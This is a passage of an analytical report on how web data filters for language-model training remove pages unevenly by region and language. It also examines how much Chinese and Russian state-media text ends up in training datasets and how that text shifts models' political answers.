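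Language identification could plausibly remove more pages expressing some viewpoints than others. Suppose a government publishes entirely in the national language, while its critics in exile run sites that mix that language with English. The critics' pages would get lower scores for the national language, so a fixed threshold would remove more of them, even though the identifier doesn't assess political content. The filter could instead remove more of the government's pages if its sites had more English clutter.

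The choice of script raises a similar problem. Uyghur writers in China normally use Arabic letters, but some Uyghur text online is in Latin letters. CommonLID includes a Latin-script headline about China's repression of Uyghur religious freedom. A human labeled it Uzbek, a related language, while GlotLID labeled it Uyghur. The researchers list this as an error by GlotLID, but the spelling looks Uyghur, so GlotLID may well be right. FineWeb2 treats each script as a separate dataset with its own threshold, so two Uyghur articles on the same subject could face different filters because of their alphabet.

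## English-language pages from different world regions

Filters designed for English reject English-language pages from some parts of the world more often than those from others. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AboutMe* by running ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and comparing the results by region. Their audit predates the classifiers used for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, but developers still use some of the filters it tested, including Gopher's rules and fastText's language identifier.

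### Finding out where a website comes from

Most web addresses don't reveal a country, so the researchers used the location given on a site's "about" page. They searched 24 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 for pages with "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in the address, paired each one with a random page from the same site, and ran the filters on the random page.

Software then found the place names on each "about" page, matched them to countries, and labelled the site with the country mentioned most often. This identified a country for 6.5 million sites, or 63%. Country-specific domain endings such as .uk would have covered only about 10%.

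The researchers checked 200 "about" pages by hand. The country the software assigned matched a place actually mentioned on the page 91% of the time, but only about 79% of sites were based in or came from the country they mentioned most. A company may name its customers' countries more often than its own. Such random errors make regions look more alike, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than measured.

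The sample is mostly Western. The United States has 3.0 million of the located sites and the United Kingdom has 803,000, which together make up nearly 60%. India has 335,000, sub-Saharan Africa 203,000, and Latin America and the Caribbean 134,000.

### What the filters removed

Gopher's rules have fixed limits, so the audit could measure their removal rates directly. It grouped countries into 15 regions, mostly following the United Nations' definitions, and listed the five most and five least affected:

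| Region | Pages that Gopher's rules removed |
|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Southern Asia | 30% |
| South-eastern Asia, Western Asia, Northern Africa | 29% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 27% |
| Northern America, Northern Europe, Western Europe, Central Asia | 26% |

Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America are on neither list, so their rates must be between 27% and 29%. The rates therefore don't split simply between rich countries and the Global South, although the Central Asian figure comes from only 4,600 sites.

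The differences between regions were modest, with the filters removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. The subject of the website mattered much more, with removal rates ranging from 19% for legal sites to 47% for women's fashion. The filters most often removed pages for their length, usually because they had fewer than 50 words. About 20% of all pages failed the length test, 13% were too repetitive, and 10% had too few common English words.

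The other nine filters give scores, and developers have used many thresholds. To compare them, the researchers removed roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with each filter. Two of the language identifiers, CLD2 and langdetect, gave many pages the same score, so they removed only 5.2% and 8.7%.

CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This test removed every page that scored below 0.99. *The Pile* also used CLD2 but set its threshold at 0.5, so it would have removed fewer pages. The fastText test was more realistic because its threshold came out at 0.68, close to RefinedWeb's 0.65.

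The audit also found that the trained quality classifiers behaved much like topic filters. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of pages, the three classifiers whose reference text included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia kept 27–32% of pages from news and media sites. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, with correlations of about 0.2. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages, with Gopher's rules removing 25.9% of the former and 28.3% of the latter. The news results are encouraging for a small newspaper, but the audit doesn't report them by region.

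### Topic, other languages and foreign names

Asian pages score low partly because of their websites' topics. The researchers sorted the sites into 50 topics, and 29.2% of Eastern Asian sites fell into a single one, with the keywords "quality", "equipment" and "production". Many of these are probably manufacturers' sites. Low-scoring pages on similar topics often consisted of product names and specifications.

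However, that topic doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. It accounts for 2.4% of all sites, and its share in Eastern Asia is about 27 percentage points higher. Gopher's rules removed 32% of pages on this topic and about 28% of all pages, so the extra sites would raise Eastern Asia's removal rate by only about one point (0.27 × 4). Its rate is five points above Northern Europe's. CLD2 removed 13% of pages on this topic and 5.2% of all pages, so the same calculation adds about two points. That would make removal about 1.4 times as likely as average, whereas pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Other product-heavy topics may add to the effect.

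Another explanation is that many pages contain languages besides English. Regions with more paragraphs labelled as non-English had lower average English scores, with a correlation of −0.79 averaged across the four language identifiers. The other languages were the expected ones, such as Chinese in Eastern Asia, Spanish in Latin America and Polish in Eastern Europe. Some pages switched between languages, while others repeated the same text in several.

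If a page has a complete, usable English article followed by its Chinese translation, a filter that gives the whole page one score may discard both versions. Filtering each paragraph separately would keep the English one.

But the identifiers had mislabelled as non-English some English paragraphs that contained names of products, people and places from outside the English-speaking world. The invented dam report would contain many names of Indonesian villages and officials, so it could lose points even if it were entirely in English and the extractor had removed all the clutter.

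The audit doesn't report how many low scores came from mislabelled names and how many from real foreign-language text. This matters because filtering by paragraph would help with bilingual pages but could delete English paragraphs full of local names, and those paragraphs may be the most informative part of a local news report.

### Asia still scores lowest after controls

The researchers then predicted each filter's score using regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors were the page's length, the site's topic and continent, whether an individual or an organisation ran the site, and whether it came from one of five "core" English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand).

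The table shows predicted scores relative to an otherwise similar African page, in standard deviations. The figures for the United States and the United Kingdom are the sum of the continent's effect and the effect of being a core English-speaking country. For example, the American figure for fastText is −0.078 + 0.112 = +0.034.

| Language identifier | Asia | Latin America and the Caribbean | Europe outside the UK | United States | United Kingdom |
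|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | −0.15 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| CLD2 | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| CLD3 | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| langdetect | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Asian pages score lowest with all four identifiers. African pages score almost as high as American ones, perhaps because South Africa and Nigeria, where English is an official language, account for over 40% of the African sites.

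The average differences in score between regions are small. With fastText, an Asian page two-thirds longer than an African one would get the same score. All the factors together explained 17.5% of the variation in fastText's scores and only 0.9% in CLD2's. The gap in removals can still be large, because CLD2 gives nearly every page a top score and a threshold removes only the few that fall below it.

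The regression also doesn't control for paragraphs in other languages. It suggests that topic and length don't fully explain Asia's low scores, but it can't distinguish the effect of bilingual pages from the effect of the language identifiers' mistakes.

With the same controls, however, three of the four trained quality classifiers scored Asian pages higher than American ones, while CCNet's perplexity filter scored them lower. For these older filters, the disadvantage for Asian pages therefore seems to come more from language identification than from the trained classifiers. The researchers ran no regression for Gopher's rules, which don't produce a score.

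They also tested whether filters favour richer countries and found no reliable link with gross domestic product (GDP). Three filters showed weak correlations, but these disappeared without China, which has a very large economy and was often the most heavily filtered country. The test used total GDP rather than GDP per person. India ranks far above Norway on total GDP, so the test provides little evidence about whether filters disadvantage people in poorer countries.

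### Why the full gap could be larger

The audit included only pages that fastText scored above 0.5 for English, so it missed English articles with enough foreign-language clutter to score lower. If such pages are more common in Asia, the audit understates the regional gap.

The researchers also tested each filter separately, while real pipelines apply several in a row. Suppose CLD2 removes 5% of Northern European pages and therefore 12% of Eastern Asian ones. If it and Gopher's rules fail pages independently, the share that survives both is:

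- Northern Europe: 0.74 × 0.95 = 70%
- Eastern Asia: 0.69 × 0.88 = 61%

The gap grows from 5 percentage points to about 10. If every page that fails CLD2 also fails Gopher's rules, it stays at 5.

Other limits could bias the results in either direction. The audit leaves out sites without an "about" page and uses one page per site, so a national newspaper counts the same as a furniture shop. It didn't compare the amount of boilerplate on pages from each region, so its results can't show whether Gopher's rules treated equally cluttered pages differently by region. It also recorded each site's region but not its viewpoint. The most common topic among Northern African sites was travel, and the researchers note that people may write such sites for outsiders.

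### Where C4's pages are hosted

An older audit gives much more dramatic regional figures, but they don't measure removal. Dodge and colleagues took 175,000 random web addresses from C4 and looked up the country of the server behind each one. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages, or about 90,000. The researchers compared this with the countries they estimated to have the next-largest English-speaking populations:

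| Country | Pages as a share of the US count | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3.4% | 3,050 |
| Philippines | 0.1% | 90 |
| Pakistan | 0.06% | 54 |
| Nigeria | 0.03% | 27 |

These figures describe only the finished dataset. India's share is 3.4% there, but in the raw crawl it might have been 3.5%, in which case the filters hardly changed it, or 10%. Dodge and colleagues also released the English part of the crawl before cleaning, so someone could look up the servers in both versions and calculate removal rates.

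The AboutMe results suggest that filtering is a small part of the explanation. Gopher's rules removed 30% of pages from India's region and 26% from the US's region. If those rates applied to the two countries, filtering would reduce India's count only from 3.6% of the US count to 3.4%. C4 used different filters, including a very strict language threshold, so the real effect could be larger.

A server's location is also a poor guide to where a website comes from, because many publishers rent servers abroad. AboutMe, which locates sites using their own descriptions, has 11% as many sites from India as from the United States, and 1% as many from Nigeria. The Nigerian figure is more than 30 times the corresponding figure from C4. AboutMe counts sites and the C4 audit counts pages, but such a large difference suggests that many Nigerian sites use foreign servers.

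### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Pages can also be scarce because Common Crawl never collected them. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for Mozilla, interviewed the archive's director and main crawl engineer about how they choose what to fetch. The process worked like this:

1. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which had about 25 billion entries in August 2023.
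2. It gives each domain a score called harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a crawler can reach the domain by following links.
3. It adjusts the score according to when it last fetched the page, to make room for pages it has missed or not visited recently.
4. It sets a cutoff that fills the crawl, which then held three to five billion pages, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores.

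The usual formula for harmonic centrality is

H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other domains y

where *d* is the smallest number of links needed to get from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to the site adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. Suppose 1,000 domains link directly to a national newspaper and another 100,000 are two links away. They add 51,000 to its score. If a local newspaper has 10 direct links, 1,000 domains two links away and 100,000 three links away, they add only about 33,800.

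The formula does not use country or language, but it favours publishers that many other sites link to. This particularly disadvantages local newspapers that readers find mainly through Facebook, because Facebook blocks Common Crawl, so the crawler cannot collect the links there. About half of each crawl consists of addresses that Common Crawl has fetched before, which also helps established sites. Common Crawl runs a separate news crawl, but only one of the 47 language models that Baack reviewed used it.

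This could plausibly explain why some regions have so few pages. The crawl engineer said he would work on language and regional coverage first if he had more time and resources. But Baack doesn't estimate how many pages are missing from each region, and some regions may also publish less in English.

### Newer counts by region

More recent studies cover much larger datasets, but those discussed here don't measure how many pages filters removed from African, South Asian or Latin American news sites. The largest is by Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, who used web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They could label only 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents. The counts for English in five regions were:

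| Region | English documents |
|---|---|
| Oceania | 719.0 million |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million |
| Central America | 18.8 million |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million |

The United Kingdom alone had 1.33 billion. These counts include only what survived filtering, and most people in Central America and Central Asia don't publish in English. The counts also favour sites that Common Crawl visits often, because FineWeb keeps repeats across crawls.

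The full English dataset had enough Caribbean text in every cultural category the researchers examined. An earlier version of the analysis, which used only about a fiftieth of the data, seemed to show too little in all of them. Small samples can therefore make a region with relatively little text look absent.

The region labels are uncertain too. Even among the highest-confidence labels, only 22% matched the country of the server and 41% matched the region declared in the page's code. The 22% figure is another reason to be cautious about C4's hosting data.

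A large set of documents may still come from only a few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents for each of 5,954 combinations of language and region. In 34% of these combinations, a single domain supplied more than half the documents. Some combinations depended entirely on one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations.

The evidence on Latin America is thinner. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of text, video and speech datasets on average. That audit also covered dataset contents. Li and colleagues' collection of state media includes 136 countries but leaves out any with 10,000 pages or fewer, so it can't show which countries have the fewest pages.

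Stranisci and colleagues found that, among sentences flagged by at least one harm filter, C4's word list caught 82.2% of those mentioning Eastern Asia, 46.4% of those mentioning Western Europe and 43.4% of those mentioning Southern Asia. As with Central America, these figures aren't removal rates.

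## State-affiliated content: what the filters keep and what they lose

Regional counts group state news agencies with the independent newspapers they compete with. To measure how much state-affiliated content passes the filters, researchers have to identify it by its outlet or by the text itself, and the two methods produce very different estimates.

### Finding state text by its wording

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a multilingual dataset from 2023. They compared its Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. Those counts come from Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the study, *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

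The project's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. A program splits each document into words, lists every run of five, and calculates the document's cosine similarity to the reference articles. If no run occurs twice in a text, that is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the document × runs in the reference article)

A document counts as a match if it scores 0.2 or above. Two 600-word texts each contain 596 five-word runs, so they must share at least 120 to match. A single copied passage of 124 words would be enough.

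This test tolerates clutter far better than the MinHash comparison that pipelines use to find duplicates. A page of nearly 15,000 words, most of them menus and comments, would still match if it contained a complete copy of a 600-word script. But because the test measures only shared wording, a 600-word rebuttal that quotes 124 words of an official article would also match, even though it doesn't endorse the article.

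About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-affiliated text. That is roughly 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the share from Baidu. The comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts state text on any site but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own domain.

The rate was much higher for political text. The companion page reports a peak of 24%, for documents with keywords about the Communist Party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee). A university press release by Clark and Kiderra, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, gives the peak as 23%. Neither source explains the difference, which is too small to matter. Both figures cover only the keyword group with the highest match rate, not all political documents.

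Clark and Kiderra also report that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The other 88%, about 2.7 million documents, came from other websites.

Documents from Chinese government domains, whether or not they match the scripted news or the app, make up 1.65% of the Chinese text whose web addresses are known. That is about 2.3 million documents. The 12% of matches that come from these domains amount to only about 370,000, so at least five in six government documents didn't match the scripted news or the app. A developer who blocked every government domain would lose a lot of other official text and still keep most of the scripted news.

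Counting by outlet gives a much lower figure. Li and colleagues found that 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2 came from state and public media domains. The datasets and definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from text republished on other sites.

### What CulturaX's filters removed

The 3.1 million documents had already been through a lot of filtering. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) explain in *CulturaX*, the dataset combines mC4 with four releases of OSCAR, both of which had their own filters. The researchers then ran a second language identifier over mC4 and dropped documents on which the two identifiers disagreed. The later steps cut the Chinese text by half:

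| Step | Chinese documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 444.4 million | |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 444.0 million | 0.1% |
| Twelve tests on each document | 258.4 million | 42% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 222.4 million | 14% |
| Removal of repeated web addresses | 218.6 million | 2% |

(Waight and colleagues counted 189.5 million Chinese documents in the dataset, not 218.6 million. Neither team explains the difference.)

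The blocklist is the French university's list that RefinedWeb also used. The twelve tests cover length, number of lines, short lines, repetition, special characters, common words, flagged words, the language score, and perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. For each test and language, the pipeline removes roughly the worst-scoring 10% of documents.

Fifty-eight percent of documents passed all twelve tests, compared with the 28% (0.9¹²) expected if the tests were independent, so many of the rejected documents must have failed several tests at once, as a page full of menus would. A scripted news article on a tidy page should pass most of the tests easily, and none of them checks who wrote the text.

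Like the other counts of finished datasets, the 1.64% can't show whether the filters favour state text. About 49% of all the Chinese documents survived, so the survival rate of state text depends on how common it was at the start:

| State text's share before filtering | Share of state text that survived |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 81% |
| 1.64% | 49% |
| 3.0% | 27% |

The filters kept state text much more often than other text in the first case, equally often in the second, and less often in the third. All three cases are consistent with a final share of 1.64%. Duplicate removal complicates the calculation further, because widely reprinted text would lose more copies even if every quality test treated it the same as other text.

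Researchers could settle the question for CulturaX by running the same match on the Chinese text in mC4 and OSCAR before Nguyen and colleagues filtered it, though the result would still leave out whatever mC4 and OSCAR had already removed. The match rate was highest, at 2.1%, in the part of CulturaX that came from mC4. This may be because long official paragraphs would easily pass mC4's line-length rule, which is strict for Chinese. But mC4 and OSCAR draw on different crawls, and that difference alone could explain the higher rate.

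### Whether the text changes a model's answers

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of state text by further training separate copies of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on scripted state news, other state-controlled news, and general Chinese text from CulturaX. They then asked each copy about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a model with no extra training. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

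After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a model gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons in Chinese, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. Other state news moved answers in the government's favour by less, and general Chinese web text by less still. The effect extended to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

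In one example, the original model's response in Chinese described China as autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, its response described China as democratic.

The 80% is the share of comparisons won, so it doesn't show how far each answer moved. The test was also unrealistic, because the extra articles came in one block at the end of training, when a model is most sensitive to new text. A developer who used CulturaX would mix the same material into a far larger amount of other text. The researchers urge caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The experiment shows that this kind of text can change a model's politics, and that scripted news does so more than ordinary Chinese writing.

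Evidence from commercial models is less direct. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed 3–10% correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. The researchers also had nine people compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. On questions about China, the raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the ratings showed no real difference between the two languages.

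The last study described in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The researchers asked models about each country's government in its own language and in English, then compared the difference with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured the government compared with the English ones. In countries with the freest press there was little difference, and sometimes a slight one in the opposite direction. A later run on 38 countries with a newer model, GPT-5.5, showed the same pattern.

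The researchers stress that this is a correlation. State articles in the training data could produce it, but so could a shortage of critical articles, because journalists in such countries can't publish criticism and critics abroad may write in English. Filtering out every state article would address only the first cause.

### In the crawl or in the training data

State media is easy to find in Common Crawl. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found 325. A developer's filters may still remove those pages.

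*Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for several propaganda operations. It then gave the openings of known texts to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. If the model continued a text almost word for word, that text had probably appeared many times in its training data.

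| Material | In Common Crawl | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not tested, because most of it is too recent |
| Article by Russia's RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| RRN, a site run by Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
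| Articles on the sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | Not reproduced |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, circulated through Glassbridge | Text present | Reproduced almost word for word |

The Pravda figure therefore describes only the crawl. It is small next to the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl, though the growth is striking. Pravda's sites help crawlers by publishing a full list of their pages. DFRLab predicts the material will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That may be right, but the audit didn't measure that effect, and a developer's filters could still remove most of the pages.

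The RT result is much stronger because it shows that the article reached the model. It doesn't show where Meta got the text, which could have come from RT's own site, another site that republished it, or a source outside Common Crawl.

The result for RRN is harder to interpret. Meta's filters may have removed RRN's pages, which is roughly how DFRLab interprets it. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly text that occurs many times, so Llama could have trained on thousands of RRN articles without being able to reproduce any of them.

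The Glassbridge articles were lost by accident. Their sites load text through scripts, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article. An independent newspaper with the same kind of website would be lost too. The press releases survived because their text was in the HTML. The CGTN release also ran on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so blocking Glassbridge's domains might not have kept it out of the model.

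### Why blocking domains misses republished text

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a model that the Latvian company Tilde built from several existing datasets, including CulturaX and FineWeb2. To keep out Russian state propaganda, Tilde blocked domains that authorities in the EU had restricted, using lists such as the one from Latvia's media regulator.

The *TildeOpen LLM* team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining text. They then filtered out whole topics from the Russian text, as an earlier section described, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. State and public outlets supply about 1% of the Russian pages in FineWeb2, so the topic filter probably removed far more than copies of state articles. The team doesn't report how much propaganda either step removed, or whether the model's answers changed.

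A domain list fails here because, judging by the Chinese figures, most copies of state text are on sites outside the list. If Russian state text spread as widely as the Chinese scripts did, even a perfect list of government and news domains would catch only about one copy in eight.

State material can also spread through quotations in other outlets' articles. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* traces quotations through Russian news outlets. It estimates that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state media had, state media had caused 24.2% of those uses on average. The figure for Echo of Moscow, an independent radio station, was 24.7%. That would be a poor reason for a filter to delete the station's reports, especially as a journalist may quote an official in order to challenge them.

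Respected sites can carry state-affiliated content too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles often cited Pravda domains. If an editor repeats a false claim from Pravda, the claim enters the dataset under Wikipedia's address, and a quality classifier is likely to give it a high score.

Matching by wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch many more copies. A developer could compare each page with a collection of known state articles and delete the matching passages, or the whole page when almost everything on it matches. This requires an up-to-date collection for every government of interest, and it would miss paraphrases and translations. A strict version would also remove long passages that critics quote from state articles.

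### Should developers remove state media?

The best argument for removal is that the web doesn't represent opinion fairly. A government can publish the same account on hundreds of sites for free while preventing its critics from publishing at all. A model trained on the result may repeat the official account without attribution. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, and their experiment suggests that a fairly small amount of scripted text can affect a model. Keeping state outlets in the training data therefore has political consequences, even if the developer never considered the choice.

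Removal also costs very little in English. State and public media together made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025.

It costs much more in some small languages. The last column below multiplies Li and colleagues' figures to estimate how much of each language a ban on government-controlled outlets would remove from FineWeb2:

| Language | Pages from state and public media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Share of all pages lost |
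|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |

The true losses could be higher, because some outlets have no label. State-affiliated pages may be among the better-written ones in languages where much of the remaining web text is machine-translated or religious. On the other hand, the case for removing them is often strongest in the languages that would lose the most text. Uyghur, for example, is the language in which it matters most to keep a model from learning the Chinese government's account of Uyghur life.

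Filtering out state outlets also removes official records, including laws, court decisions, election results, speeches and public health notices. Historians and journalists need to know what a government said even when it was lying. A model trained without the Kremlin's account of Crimea would be worse at explaining or rebutting it. In Li and colleagues' data, Russian state media writes that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media writes that Russia annexed it. A model needs both versions in its training data to identify the first as a political claim.

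Developers must also decide whose state media to block. The database that Li and colleagues used lists state media in Singapore, Qatar (including Al Jazeera) and South Africa as entirely controlled, along with the Kenya News Agency and, since 2025, Voice of America. A rule based on this label would remove a good deal of the English-language journalism about the Global South that isn't written in London or New York. Blocking only Russian and Chinese state media would be easier to defend on grounds of harm, but harder to present as neutral.

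Keeping every side's account also has problems. Li and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to consult while answering 720 questions about disputed territories. Every model answered more consistently across languages when given articles from all the countries with a claim than when given articles only from the country whose language the question was in. But the answers also agreed less with Wikipedia, which the study used to measure accuracy. The models consulted the articles while answering, so training on them might have a different effect.

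Removing state articles also would not restore the accounts that censors have deleted from text in simplified characters, the script used in mainland China. Ahmed and colleagues asked chatbots the same questions in simplified characters and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. ChatGPT described camps and persecution when asked about the Uyghurs in traditional characters, but mentioned only "some tense relations" when asked in simplified ones.

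Blocking is most justified for covert networks such as Pravda, which mostly add copies of material available elsewhere. For openly official outlets, limiting how many copies of an article a model is trained on would usually be better than deleting them all. A limit keeps a record of what they published while reducing the advantage of mass republication. Developers could also search for independent and exile media in the same language, which a filter alone can't add.

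### Does polished official text pass more easily?

State outlets have reliable funding, professional editors and little need for advertising, while many independent newspapers depend on advertisements, related-story boxes and reader comments. Most filters penalise this clutter, so they might remove independent reporting more often than state content, even without detecting anything about politics.

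No published study seems to have compared how often filters remove state and independent news pages from the same crawl. The studies above examine either the raw crawl or the finished dataset.

Quality filters could plausibly favor state outlets. CulturaX removes pages with too many short lines and pages whose text looks unlike Wikipedia, so formal prose on a clean page should pass both tests. Paywalls could add to the effect, because state outlets rarely have them. If a crawler receives only the first two sentences of an independent newspaper's article, a minimum-length rule will probably delete them, while the state agency's full report passes.

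There are also reasons to doubt it. Most of the matching Chinese documents were outside known government and news domains, so much of the surviving state text was on other people's websites, which may be as cluttered as newspaper sites. Official sites can be badly built or hacked, as the gambling spam on Chinese government domains showed. Slogans and long lists of officials' titles could fail repetition and common-word tests. In the study of GPT-3's filter, articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, although that test didn't separate state media from the rest.

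The shift in FineWeb towards controlled outlets probably has causes other than the one the hypothesis proposes. FineWeb applies the same rules to every crawl, so a change in the rules can't explain a change over time. Around late 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while those from independent ones held steady. Li and colleagues attribute the later jump, which began in 2024, to opt-outs. The "independent" group also consists of public broadcasters such as the BBC, so we can infer little from it about newspapers funded by advertising.

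Sites' decisions to block crawlers could easily affect the balance of state and independent content more than the filters do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. The study didn't measure state media separately, but suppose state outlets block Common Crawl's crawler as rarely as misinformation sites do, and independent outlets block it as often as reputable sites do. If a country has equal numbers of state and independent pages, and 5% of the state pages and 45% of the independent ones are blocked, the state's share of the crawl rises from 50% to 63% before any filter runs. To have the same effect alone, filters would have to keep only 58 independent pages for every 100 state pages.

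Researchers could also test this hypothesis with the two published versions of FineWeb2, from before and after its heuristic rules were applied. Li and colleagues have already compiled 1,183 web addresses of state and public media in 173 countries. Researchers would need to add a matching list of private and exile newspapers, then compare how often the rules removed each group's pages.
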